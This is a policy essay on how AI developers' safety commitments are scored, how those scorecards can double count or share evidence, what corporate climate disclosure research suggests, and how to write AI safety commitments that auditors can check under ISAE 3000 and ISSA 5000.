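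The ratings record whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, though an incomplete commitment can get partial credit. One criterion is having a dedicated executive in charge of risk. Anthropic got 75% for documenting a similar position in detail, while Microsoft, Cohere and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, got 25% each for mentioning a related role, and most of the others got nothing. A company could therefore keep its credit even if it appointed a weak executive, and a company with a strong executive could get no credit because its framework doesn't mention the position.

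Anthropic's 34% means that, by weight, its framework contained about a third of what the study looked for, not that the company has a third of its risks under control. The researchers acknowledge that a low score may also be natural for a young industry, because the study compares it with industries that have had decades to write their rules.

A more useful number is the study's "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best company on each criterion. It is 54%, three times the median. A company can't easily argue that the commitments behind that score are impossible to make, since at least one competitor has already written down each of them. The gap between the ceiling and the median is widest for governance, at 75% against 20%, and narrowest for measuring risk, at 39% against 17%. This is probably because any company can copy a bank's audit committee, but nobody yet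 knows how to measure some of the risks.

According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026. The 34% figure comes from the earlier study, which predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, so it should be cited with its date.

### The Seoul deadline and the transparency index

Deadlines are easier to score than governance commitments. The Seoul signatories promised in May 2024 to publish their frameworks by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. The Midas Project set up a website, the Seoul tracker, to monitor whether they did.

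Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had published theirs by around the deadline. xAI published a draft in February and said a final version would follow within three months, but didn't publish it until August. Whether xAI met the deadline depends on whether a draft counts, which the signatories hadn't specified.

Other cases can be judged without interpretation or a panel of experts. Twenty companies have signed the commitment to publish a framework, but in 2025 Stelling and colleagues found 12 published frameworks. In June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, Mistral and Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu) still had none, according to the Future of Life Institute. Both companies therefore broke a clear commitment.

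Passing this kind of test is weak evidence of quality, however. Cohere published a framework, as it had promised, and that framework received the 8% score.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers started in 2023, scores companies on 100 indicators of disclosure, covering what went into a model, what the model can do and how people use it. In the 2025 edition the average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall in the average came from new indicators and newly included companies, so it doesn't reliably measure growing secrecy.

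IBM's scores also show how much the choice of questions matters. It got only 53% from Wang and colleagues, who borrowed their yes-or-no method from this index. The two assessments were made at different times, but they also cover different subjects. A company can be very open about its training data yet have published little about attacking its own models before release.

### How a scorecard can count one thing twice

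A scorecard gives double credit when one action raises a company's marks in several places. The Future of Life Institute's index has a domain for safety frameworks, with four indicators. Its information sharing domain has another indicator for the Seoul commitments, whose main promise was to publish a framework, and the Institute notes that this indicator "directly correlates" with the frameworks domain. Two more indicators in the information sharing domain cover whether the company reported under the Hiroshima process and whether it signed the EU code, which also requires a framework. One document from Anthropic could therefore help its grade in four places.

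The effect on the overall grade is probably modest. If a reviewer weighed all ten information-sharing indicators equally, the difference between an A and an F on the three instruments would be:

4.0 × 3/10 × 1/6 = 0.2 points

That is small next to the 2.3-point gap between Anthropic and Mistral, but it is ten times the 0.02 points that separated OpenAI from a C+. Since reviewers chose their own weights, the real effect could be larger or smaller.

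A more serious problem is that companies can get credit just for signing commitments. Four companies had no framework, and the Institute reports that they gained credit in the frameworks domain only for having signed relevant safety commitments. Two of them, Mistral and Z.ai, had signed at Seoul and then not done what they promised. Any credit for the Seoul signature rewards a broken commitment, when the breach should count against them. However, one reviewer dismissed such signatures as "generic", and Mistral still got an F in the domain.

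Graders can avoid counting the same evidence twice. Meta claimed that it had kept its White House commitment on information sharing by publishing material on its models' capabilities and limits. Wang and colleagues credited that material only under public reporting, and gave points for information sharing only if a company shared something beyond its public documents. All 16 companies also belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, and each got a point for joining a forum. The researchers didn't automatically give them another point for sharing information with the government, because they found no evidence that companies shared anything non-public through the consortium.

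### Why agreement between scorecards is weaker than it looks

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both ranked Anthropic's framework first, but their results are not fully independent. The Institute built its frameworks domain on SaferAI's indicators and consulted the evidence SaferAI had collected, so its panel could easily have missed a document that SaferAI overlooked. The panel did its own scoring, which makes its result a reasonable check on SaferAI's judgement, but a much weaker check on SaferAI's evidence or choice of indicators.

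The Institute's list of technical safety research also comes partly from AI Lab Watch, a tracker that Zach Stein-Perlman last updated in September 2025. The Institute added later papers and more companies. Stein-Perlman also runs AISafetyClaims.org, the website that criticised companies' conclusions about dangerous capabilities. Reusing good work is sensible, and the Institute is open about its sources, but someone who cited AI Lab Watch, AISafetyClaims.org and the Institute's index as three sources would be relying on one person's work more than once.

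A standard formula from statistics gives a sense of how much this matters. If *n* scorecards are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, together they are worth:

number of independent scorecards = *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*]

Three scorecards count as three independent ones if their errors are uncorrelated, but as only 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 if the correlation is 0.5. The 0.5 is invented, and the real correlation would be hard to estimate because nobody knows the correct grades. Some correlation is almost certain, though, because every scorecard here relies heavily on documents that the companies wrote about themselves. If a company exaggerated its outside testing in a system card, several scorecards could repeat the exaggeration, and their agreement would make it look better supported.

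Someone who needs a second opinion should therefore look for different evidence before a different grader. Court filings, a government institute's test results and accounts from former staff are harder for a company to control. The Institute's index uses some journalism and company surveys, while Wang and colleagues excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis because they thought it fairer to let companies control their own scores by deciding what to publish. Excluding those sources makes sense if the aim is to encourage disclosure, but it makes the scores less useful for finding out what a company would rather hide.

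### Which question each scorecard answers

Scorecards can be useful even when the overall grade is crude. Wang and colleagues cite a study of a similar index that scored technology companies on digital rights. The researcher interviewed people at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups and found that the index gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information that they could adapt to their own purposes. The same should hold for AI, especially where a scorecard's compilers publish the answers behind each grade, because a campaigner can do more with a specific finding, such as "no published framework 16 months after the deadline", than with an F.

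| Scorecard | What it can tell a reader | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Which White House commitments a company had publicly documented by the end of 2024 | Whether a company with a zero had done the work in private, or what it has done since |
| Future of Life Institute | How seven experts judged nine companies on evidence up to June 2026 | How far the experts disagreed, or how much any indicator counted |
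| Stelling and colleagues | Which commitments a framework contained, and which ones competitors had already made | Whether the commitments were adequate or the company kept them |
| Seoul tracker | Whether a signatory published a framework by the deadline | Whether the framework was any good |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | How much a company disclosed about its main model | Whether the model was safe |

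A hospital cannot learn from any of these grades whether someone independent has tested the model it plans to use. The Institute's evidence sheets are more useful for this than its letter grades, because they name the model under review and have a separate entry for outside testing before release. But the Summer 2026 sheets cover models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer ones. A hospital planning to use a newer model would have to ask for the same evidence about it.

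## What corporate climate reporting shows

Few AI safety commitments have reached an end date, so there is little evidence on what happens to them. Corporate climate targets are older and hundreds have expired, which lets researchers compare what companies promised with what they later reported. *Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026) reports that 84% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, disclosed a climate target in 2025.

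*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies began with inconsistent voluntary climate reports, researchers then measured what the reports contained, and a common framework and laws followed. It places AI risk reporting at the start of the same path.

### An index of vague commitments

Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions*, found a way to measure vagueness across thousands of documents. They trained a language model, ClimateBERT, on about two million paragraphs of news, research abstracts and company reports. They then used it to find climate commitments in about 14,600 annual reports from some 1,500 large companies, covering 2010 to 2020, and to label each one specific or non-specific. A specific commitment contains something quantifiable. The cheap talk index is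 the non-specific share:

cheap talk index = non-specific commitments ÷ all commitments

Suppose a company's report contains 20 climate commitments. Eight are specific, such as "we will cut our factories' emissions by 30% by 2030", and 12 are vague, such as "we aim to lead on sustainability". The index is the vague share, 12/20 = 60%. If the company repeats all 20 the next year and adds ten specific ones, the index falls to 12/30 = 40%, even though the 12 vague commitments are unchanged. The index also doesn't measure whether a specific commitment is ambitious or whether the company kept it.

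Between 2010 and 2020 the companies' commitments increased by nearly 20%, while the index rose by almost 80% of its starting value, according to Bingler and colleagues. They also compared companies that took part in three climate initiatives with those that didn't:

| Initiative | What it involves | Difference in the index |
|---|---|---|
| Climate Action 100+ | Investors press chosen companies on climate | 4 to 6 percentage points lower |
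| Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) | Companies publicly support a set of reporting recommendations | About 4 points higher |
| Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) | An outside body approves a company's target | None detectable |

The TCFD result was weaker for 2017 to 2020. None of these differences establishes cause and effect, because investors chose which companies to press and companies chose whether to support the TCFD. But public support for a voluntary framework did not indicate that a company's own commitments were specific, which is a reason not to infer much from the list of signatories to an AI accord.

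The evidence that "cheap talkers" increase their emissions more is weaker than the headline finding suggests. Bingler and colleagues found no link over the full period. In 2017 to 2020, total emissions grew faster at companies with a higher cheap-talk index, but the link with emissions from companies' own operations and energy use was significant in only one of two regressions.

Other research points the other way. *Do firms walk the climate talk?* (Dzieliński, Eugster and colleagues, 2024) studied 4,921 companies and found that companies tended to cut emissions after their managers talked more about climate on investor calls than the company's characteristics would predict. The study measured the amount of talk, not its vagueness, so both results could be right. *Measuring climate credibility?* sensibly concludes that heavy climate talk alongside rising emissions can flag a company for investigation,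 but is "not a distance between a specific promise and its fulfillment".

Companies can also act on climate without making a commitment. In *Discourse vs emissions* (2025), 42.9% of the firms with no explicit climate commitment disclosed specific, verifiable actions.

The index would need a different definition of "specific" for AI safety. None of the phrases quoted earlier from the eight commitments on outside testing contains a number, so the index for them would be 100%, even though an outsider could say what would breach most of them. If the criterion were "falsifiable" instead, only the promise to consider outsiders' results would clearly fail, and the index would be one in eight, or 12.5%. A stricter reader would also fail the EU code's commitment because of the words "as appropriate", which would raise the index to 25%.

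### Targets that companies missed or dropped

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examines the outcomes of emissions targets that ended in 2020. It covers 1,041 companies that reported to CDP, an organisation that collects climate data from companies.

| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 60.8% |
| Missed | 88 | 8.5% |
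| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% |
| **Total** | **1,041** | **100%** |

A target "disappeared" if the company had not met it and stopped reporting on it before the final results, but still reported to CDP on other things. When 2020 came, for example, the financial statements of the airline Finnair did not mention its target for that year, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Finnair had set new targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045.

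Leaving out the vanished targets makes companies look much more reliable:

without vanished targets: 633 ÷ (633 + 88) = 88%

with vanished targets as failures: 633 ÷ 1,041 = 61%

The second figure probably understates companies' success, since some replaced a target with a more ambitious one. Jiang and colleagues could use companies' own data to work out the results for vanished targets that covered total emissions, and 63.2% of these companies would have missed. If the same proportion applied to all 320 companies whose targets vanished, about 118 would have succeeded and the overall success rate would be 72%. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, because only 15% happened in 2020.

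The failures drew little attention. Journalists reported the failures of only three of the 88 companies that missed their targets. Jiang and colleagues found 78 sustainability reports from those companies, and only a third acknowledged the miss. They found no significant effect on share prices, media sentiment or shareholder proposals. Environmental ratings did not generally fall either, although one agency gave lower scores to companies that had missed easy targets. But announcing the targets had improved both media sentiment and environmental ratings.

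All three companies that journalists covered had admitted missing their climate targets. Around the time the articles appeared, FedEx's share price fell by 4.2% and Kraft Heinz's by 5.8%, relative to what the researchers expected. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that a company may do better to drop a target quietly than to report missing it.

A review of AI commitments that started from the companies' current documents would repeat the 88% error. For example, a review of only published safety frameworks would not show that Mistral and Z.ai broke their Seoul commitment to publish one.

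### Renewable energy certificates

Companies report their direct emissions as scope 1 and the emissions from energy they buy, mainly electricity, as scope 2. SBTi's *Addressing the challenges of scope 2 emissions reporting* (2022) explains that the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the main accounting standard, requires companies to report two scope 2 figures. The location-based figure uses the average emissions of the local grid. The market-based figure depends on the company's purchasing choices, including renewable energy certificates, which generators of renewable electricity can sell separately from the electricity.

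Suppose a factory uses 1,000 megawatt hours a year from a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt hour, and buys certificates for 600 of them:

location-based = 1,000 × 0.4 = 400 tonnes

market-based = (1,000 − 600) × 0.4 = 160 tonnes

A factory that buys renewable energy certificates from a wind farm can report, for example, a 60% cut in its emissions. But if the wind farm would have produced the same electricity anyway, as much carbon dioxide enters the atmosphere as before.

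In 2022 a team led by Anders Bjørn examined 115 companies with SBTi-approved targets. The companies' scope 2 emissions fell by 31% between 2015 and 2019 if renewable energy certificates are counted, but by only 10% if they are not, according to the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Companies’ Climate Goals in Jeopardy from Flawed Energy Credits*. The companies were following the accounting rules, and the SBTi replied that its approach was based on the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's guidance.

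Excluding every certificate may be too strict, because some purchases probably do help to pay for new wind or solar farms. In *Up to half of companies would be behind on their climate targets*, Bjørn, Lund and Brander (2025) assessed 206 companies, counting only certificates that met proposed rules on the distance to the generator, the generator's age and the type of purchase contract. The companies' combined cut in scope 2 emissions fell only from 21% to 17%, but the share of companies behind on their targets rose from 28% to 50%. Stricter counting can therefore change the assessment of many individual companies while barely changing the industry total.

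Publishing two figures would also help clarify OpenAI's disputed 20% pledge. One would cover superintelligence alignment and the other AI safety in general, so readers could see how much of the total depends on the broader definition.

### Why supply-chain emissions overlap

Scope 3 covers emissions elsewhere in a company's value chain, from its suppliers to the customers who use its products. One company's scope 3 emissions are therefore another company's direct emissions. If a lorry emits 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide while delivering a supermarket's goods, three companies can correctly report them:

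| Company | Scope | Tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Haulage firm that burns the diesel | 1 | 100 |
| Oil company that sold the diesel | 3 | 100 |
| Supermarket that hired the haulage firm | 3 | 100 |
| **Naive total** | | **300** |

This overlap is deliberate, unlike the double claiming of carbon credits. Scope 3 is meant to show which emissions a company might influence. For example, the supermarket could hire a firm with electric lorries. But adding scope 3 figures across companies would greatly overstate total emissions, because scope 3 emissions are on average 11.4 times scopes 1 and 2 combined, according to a CDP report cited in *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains*. Scope 1 figures can be added as long as each source belongs to only one company. Jiang and colleagues did this to estimate that their sample emitted 2.5 billion tonnes in 2020, about 5% of the world's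 annual emissions.

AI safety tests can be double counted in the same way when a developer, a cloud company that sells access to its model and a bank that uses the model all cite the same outside evaluation. If each company reported whether it had commissioned the test, readers could count it only for the company that did.

### Compulsory disclosure

In 2013 Britain began requiring listed companies to report their emissions, while many similar companies elsewhere in Europe did not have to. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared the two groups. The British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross margins.

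Witney (2026) reviewed this and other research on the British rule in *Do Climate Disclosure Mandates Help Decarbonise the Economy?* One study found a 16% fall among companies that had already disclosed their emissions voluntarily, which is odd if disclosure works mainly by revealing new information. Another found only limited evidence of substantial cuts. Witney concludes that the rule led to a one-off but lasting reduction, though he cautions that the studies don't prove causation and that nobody knows why companies responded. The rule did not cover scope 3, so the studies provide no evidence about it. *Mandatory GHG Disclosure and Corporate Emissions* (2026) looked at rules in 45 countries and found a 7.5% fall in emissions intensity, with a larger effect when a government issued the rule than when a stock exchange did.

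When a reporting law isn't enforced, many companies may not comply, as happened in France. Since 2012, organisations with more than 500 employees have had to publish emissions reports and plans to reduce their emissions. *Mandatory Carbon Disclosure* (Bourveau, Garel and Romec, 2024) found that only 53% of 2,124 private companies filed at least one report between 2014 and 2021, and that companies in carbon-intensive industries were less likely to file. It found no sign of active enforcement, and there was no fine for missing reports until an amendment in December 2015 introduced one of €1,500. Three-quarters of the plans for scope 1 emissions contained no numbers. Companies whose plans did contain numbers later made larger cuts, but this result comes from the small group that filed at least twice, and those companies may simply have cared more about emissions.

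Compulsory disclosure may also encourage companies to drop targets. In Jiang and colleagues' data, targets disappeared at 34% of companies in countries with compulsory environmental disclosure and 22% elsewhere. They suggest that companies under more pressure may find it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it. Alternatively, companies in countries without such rules may report their successes less reliably. California's AI law has much larger fines than the French law, but it would be worth counting how many companies publish what it requires before studying whether it makes them safer.

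The EU has recently reduced the reporting duties it places on companies. Before the change, they covered listed companies and large ones that met two of three thresholds: €25 million in assets, €50 million in turnover and 250 employees, according to Eubelius' *Omnibus I package*. A directive in force since March 2026 limits them to companies with more than €450 million in turnover and more than 1,000 employees, according to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*. It also limits what large companies can ask of smaller business partners, which had complained, with some justification, about the burden. As a result, large companies will probably have to estimate more of their scope 3 emissions. The progression from voluntary reports to law that Saeri and colleagues describe can evidently be reversed.

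### Outside assurance

An outside check can make a company's emissions figures look worse. Berg, Oliver Huidobro and Rigobon (2024), in *On the Importance of Assurance in Carbon Accounting*, found that companies with outside assurance reported 9.5% more emissions relative to their size than similar companies without it, most likely because companies without assurance leave things out or choose favourable assumptions. Papadopoulos (2023), in *External assurance of carbon disclosures indicates possible underestimates*, also suggests that European companies may be underreporting their emissions. An investor who took the figures at face value would therefore penalise the companies that had been more careful.

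The companies with assurance went on to cut their emissions intensity by 3.3% a year. Having an SBTi target made no detectable difference once Berg and colleagues took assurance into account. Assurance may not have caused the cuts, because a company that already intends to reduce its emissions may be more willing to pay for assurance.

There is better evidence that assurance improves the figures themselves. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *New Data on the Quality of ESG Audits Catches Regulators’ Attention* describes research in which assurance helped companies fix their accounting procedures and correct past figures, and more thorough checks had a stronger effect. Where companies disclose also seems to matter. *Climate disclosure in financial statements* found that EU companies' disclosures in their audited accounts matched their exposure to climate risk more closely than their largely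 voluntary disclosures elsewhere did.

Once the signatories of the Joint Commitment hire their auditors, their reports may likewise describe more failures than earlier ones. The increase could mean that safety has worsened or that nobody had checked for these failures before. Auditors could help readers tell the difference by applying the same checks to the previous year's records.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

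Even emissions figures are partly estimates. A company usually multiplies the fuel it buys by a standard coefficient, and it may have some choice of coefficient. But emissions have an agreed unit, the tonne, and a protocol for counting it, while catastrophic AI risk has neither. Saeri and colleagues point out that many AI risks have not yet materialised, so nobody has base rates for them, and that AI changes too quickly for past incidents to be a good guide.

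They use expert judgement instead. In their companion survey, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 under business as usual. Such estimates can help set priorities, but a company couldn't use them to show that it had cut its own contribution to a risk from, say, 2% to 1%.

Unlike tonnes of emissions, safety commitments are not interchangeable, so a company that kept nine of its ten commitments might have broken the only one that mattered that year.

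The statistical methods also work poorly for frontier AI developers, because there are far fewer of them than the 1,041 companies that Jiang and colleagues compared. But there are few enough that one person could read every framework and follow every change.

Commitments about actions can still be checked in much the same way in both fields:

| Type | Climate example | AI example | What to check |
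|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Publish a plan by June | Hire an auditor by 31 December | Whether the company did it in time |
| Procedure | Have outsiders check emissions data | Have outsiders test each model before release | A dated report for each year or model |
| Spending | Pay £2 million towards insulation | Pay £2 million into a research fund | Payment records |
| Result | Cut emissions by 30% | Cut the risk of catastrophe by 30% | Tonnes for the first; no agreed measure for the second |

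Wang and colleagues could score companies without measuring risk because most of their 30 questions fall into the first three rows. However, a completed test is only an output and does not itself reduce risk.

Companies may also report most on the harms that are easiest to discuss. Saeri and colleagues examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. The sample leaves out several leading developers that were not listed, so the figures don't describe the whole frontier industry. But a reporting standard that let each company choose which risks to report would probably produce a similar gap.

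Some climate researchers doubt that a single emissions total is the best measure. NewClimate Institute's *Transition-specific alignment targets* argues that a company's scope 3 figures may not be comparable from year to year as its business changes, and proposes adding targets for particular transitions. A carmaker might commit to making a given share of its cars electric. An AI developer could similarly commit to blocking a given share of a fixed set of attempts to get help with biological weapons. An outside tester would choose the attempts and keep them secret.

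## Writing a commitment that an auditor can check

An auditor checking a company's emissions can work from a published protocol, but one checking an AI safety commitment may have only the company's own wording. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) publishes a general standard for checking claims outside a company's financial accounts, ISAE 3000, *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*. It allows auditors to accept a job only if the criteria, meaning the benchmarks they measure the company against, are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The criteria for a commitment come mostly from its text, so an auditor should turn the job down if the text is too vague.

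The same five requirements appear in ISSA 5000, a newer standard for sustainability reports. According to IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ Relevant to European Union* (2025), it applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, so for most companies that report by calendar year, it will first apply to 2027. An auditor of AI safety claims would normally use ISAE 3000, but ISSA 5000 has more guidance on criteria. The full text is in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025).

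### The five criteria

Criteria are relevant if the results help readers make decisions. A hospital choosing a model learns little from the total hours a developer spent on red-teaming last year, because the hours may have gone to other models. A list of the models the developer released without outside tests would be more useful.

They are complete if they leave out nothing that could reasonably change those decisions. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would let developers redact their safety reports to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information. Khan calls these categories "broad enough to absorb almost anything". She adds that the blueprint's annual audit would test whether a developer followed its own framework but would not cover the redactions.

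Criteria are reliable if different auditors who apply them get reasonably consistent results. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. So two auditors could disagree about whether a company had kept a promise to limit it. xAI's 50% limit on dishonesty is easier to measure, but the criteria would also have to specify the model's settings.

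Neutral criteria are free from bias. Suppose a company reports the share of attacks that its safeguards blocked, and each year it stops testing with the attacks that got through. Its results would improve even if its safeguards didn't. ISSA 5000 suggests that auditors watch for changes in method that always make the results look better.

Finally, readers must be able to understand the criteria. ICAEW, an accountancy body based in England, says the conclusions should not be open to "significantly different interpretations". OpenAI's blueprint falls short because its provisions on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term "severe risk", and Khan found that the blueprint never defines it.

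The IAASB rules out "vague descriptions of expectations" as criteria. An auditor asked to check whether a company had "empowered" its safety team would have to request clearer criteria. If the company didn't supply them, the auditor would have to refuse the job unless a law required the audit. The company could write and publish its own criteria, but the auditor would then need to check them more closely for bias.

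Auditors offer two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, they do enough work to state an opinion that a claim is correct in all important respects. For limited assurance, they do less work and report only whether they noticed anything that suggests the claim is wrong. Criteria that are unsuitable for one level are unsuitable for the other, so choosing limited assurance would not make up for unsuitable criteria.

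ISSA 5000 also separates three questions that are easy to confuse when a company promises an audit of its controls. Suppose a developer monitors its models for attempts to break into other systems. An auditor could check whether the company has described the monitoring properly, whether the monitoring would catch such attempts if it ran as described, or whether it ran that way all year. Under the September 2026 Joint Commitment, outsiders assess whether controls work. That presumably means the second and third questions, since a system can match its description and still catch nothing. The signatories should specify this in their auditors' contracts.

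### The EU test for claims about the future

Auditors mostly check reports about the past, but EU Directive 2024/825, which has applied since 27 September 2026, sets a test for one kind of claim about the future. A claim about a company's future environmental performance can be misleading unless the company has "clear, objective, publicly available and verifiable commitments", as quoted by the law firm CMS, and a detailed, realistic plan with measurable targets, dates and resources. An independent expert must check the plan regularly, and consumers must be able to see the findings. Authorities judge each case separately, and De Brauw (2026), another law firm, notes that a claim is misleading only if it also affects consumers' decisions or is likely to.

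The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026) explains that the expert can be a private auditor or consultancy, as long as it is competent and has no conflict of interest. The directive doesn't define "regularly", and the Commission suggests a check every year or two. However, the Commission's views are preliminary, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning.

The rule does not cover AI safety claims as such. An AI company would have to meet the test to advertise that its chatbot will run on clean power by 2030, but not to promise that it will check every new model for biological risks. The EU's older, general ban on misleading consumers applies in every sector, so a false safety claim in an advertisement could still be unlawful. But both rules apply to marketing to consumers, and companies make most of their safety commitments in policy documents and agreements with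 governments.

The directive is still a useful model, particularly its requirement for a plan with resources. If a developer promises outside tests of every model, plans six releases next year and has budgeted for two tests, a reader of the plan can see the shortfall before the first release.

### A template

Wang and colleagues made three recommendations after scoring the White House commitments. A commitment should be precise about its goal and what evidence is enough to show that a company has met it. It should also target particular companies or one layer of the supply chain, since companies that only use models can't do the same things as companies that develop them. The third recommendation is public verification, for example through a report six months after signing that covers each commitment. They especially want these reports to explain what companies did differently because of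 the commitments.

Combining these recommendations with the auditing standards and the EU test gives most of the template below.

| Element | Question it answers | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Which company must act? | Wang and colleagues |
| Action | What must it do? | Wang and colleagues |
| Scope | Which models and risks are included? | ISSA 5000, on completeness |
| Trigger | What event makes the duty apply? | None of them |
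| Threshold | How much is enough? | EU directive |
| Deadline | By when? | EU directive |
| Evidence | Which records must the company keep? | ISAE 3000; Wang and colleagues |
| Checker | Who checks whether it kept the commitment? | EU directive |
| Consequence | What happens after a breach? | None of them |
| Rule for changes | How can the company alter the text? | ISSA 5000, on neutrality |
| Earlier commitments | What does this repeat or replace? | None of them |

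The three elements without a source are based on problems with existing AI commitments. The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex was about a trigger, most voluntary commitments have no consequence, and people count restatements as new commitments because few documents label them as restatements.

### Rewriting a commitment on outside testing

Suppose a developer called Example AI promises the following, in wording much like that of several summit texts:

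> We will support external testing of our models as appropriate.

"Support" could mean paying for a test or merely speaking well of testing. It is also unclear who "we" are if the company changes hands or merges. Naming the **actor** and the **action** prevents both disputes:

> Example AI, or any company that takes over its models, will pay an outside organisation to test each new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon.

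The next argument would be about what counts as a new model, as it was over Gemini 3 Deep Think. There could also be a dispute about models that only staff use. The **scope** and **trigger** need numbers:

> A new mode or version counts as a new model if it scores at least five percentage points higher than the last tested version on Test T, at the settings in the annex. The duty applies to any model that more than 100 people, inside or outside the company, will be able to use.

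The company could still hire someone for an afternoon, or have the test done after release and say that it never promised otherwise. A **threshold** and a **deadline** rule this out. The deadline also has to cover slow testers. Under OpenAI's blueprint, as Khan points out, a developer could release a model if the government's evaluators ran out of time. This version makes the release wait:

> The testers will work on each model for at least 200 hours, including at least 100 with its safeguards switched off. They will finish at least 14 days before more than 100 people can use the model. If they need longer, wider use will be delayed.

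If critics then accuse the company of testing the wrong version, it needs records that settle the matter. It also needs someone else to read them, or it will be judging its own case. The next sentences cover the **evidence** and the **checker**:

> For five years, Example AI will keep the testing contract, the testers' dated log of the exact version they tested, and daily records of how many people could use each version. Each year, an auditor who is not one of the testers will give reasonable assurance on whether the company kept this commitment and will publish the conclusion.

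A company could break a commitment that states no **consequence**, apologise, and leave the untested model on sale. It could also loosen the text on the day of a release if the commitment has no **rule for changes**.

> After a breach, Example AI will publish the facts within seven days and limit the model to 100 people until the testers finish. It will publish any change to this text 90 days in advance, and the old text will still apply to models already in training.

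The last sentence deals with **earlier commitments**, so that nobody counts this one as an addition to the total:

> This makes our 2024 Seoul commitment to external red-teaming more specific and replaces no other commitment.

The numbers are illustrative, and a real company should choose its own with its testers. This version is far longer than the original sentence, but most of the extra text could go in a standard annex that several commitments share.

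### The audit test

The auditor starts with the access records, because an untested model would not be on the company's list of tests. From these records, the auditor lists every version that more than 100 people could use during the year. For each version, the auditor finds the testers' log and checks the hours and the finishing date. If the company treated a version as too minor to test, the auditor checks its score on Test T.

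Suppose 12 models needed testing in 2027. The verdicts below use the IAASB's four types of conclusion.

| Verdict | What the auditor finds | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | All 12 models met every requirement | Unmodified: no reservations |
| Fail | Eleven did, but testers finished the other only four days before wider use | Qualified: the company kept the commitment "except for" one model |
| Fail | Nine had no outside test | Adverse: the company did not keep the commitment |
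| Unable to conclude | Eleven met every requirement, but a gap in the access records hides when wider use of the other began | Qualified, because of the missing evidence |
| Unable to conclude | Most of the records are missing | Disclaimer: the auditor gives no conclusion |

A company might be careless with its records because it would rather the auditor report "unable to conclude" than "fail". The rewritten commitment discourages this, because losing the records is itself a breach. In the last two rows, the auditor could not tell whether the company had tested its models properly but could report that the company had not kept the evidence.

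The auditor's contract should call for a conclusion on whether the company kept its commitment, rather than on the company's own statement. Suppose Example AI admits in its annual report that it released one model too early. If the contract calls for a conclusion on that statement, the IAASB requires the auditor to give an unqualified one, because the statement describes the breach correctly, and to add a paragraph that draws attention to it. The company could then quote the unqualified conclusion in a press release and leave out the paragraph.

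### Checkable but trivial commitments

Example AI could keep its new commitment and still release a model that had given testers working instructions for making a weapon, because it promised only to have the tests done. This illustrates the main objection to auditable commitments, which is that companies may promise only what is easy to measure, and a clean audit may then make a weak promise look impressive.

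There is some evidence that companies do the easy parts first. In the scores Wang and colleagues published, all 16 companies got the point for reporting their models' capabilities, which they have a commercial reason to do anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for red-teaming that covered every risk area in the commitment.

The most direct remedy is to tie a decision to the result. Example AI could add that if the testers complete more than five of 20 set tasks, it will hold back wider use until a board committee has published its reasons for going ahead. This would delay some harmless models and put staff under pressure to keep the score at five or below, as Karnofsky described at Anthropic. Outside testers could reduce that pressure by choosing the tasks and keeping them secret, but that would make it harder for the public to judge whether the tasks were difficult enough.

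A company can also publish a list of the main risks from its models, with the commitment that addresses each one and a blank where there is none. The blanks would also make it easy for auditors to see when a company has chosen a flattering scope for an audit. Under ISSA 5000, a scope may be inappropriate if it includes the flattering information and leaves out missed targets. But a company that publishes its gaps may look worse than a competitor that doesn't publish its own.

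The people who will rely on the audit, such as hospitals and regulators, could also help choose what it covers. The IAASB considers an audit more likely to serve a rational purpose when its intended users helped choose the criteria. But the negotiations could take months, and a company that disliked the result could refuse to sign a voluntary commitment.

Some important risks, such as losing control of an AI system, have no accepted measure. For these, a company can promise to have outside experts review its reasoning and to publish their disagreements. This is worth doing, but experts will differ more than auditors counting hours would, and their review wouldn't amount to assurance. Broad promises such as "we will act cautiously" are also useful, because an engineer can cite them when a danger arises that nobody foresaw. A company can list them separately as aims, not commitments.

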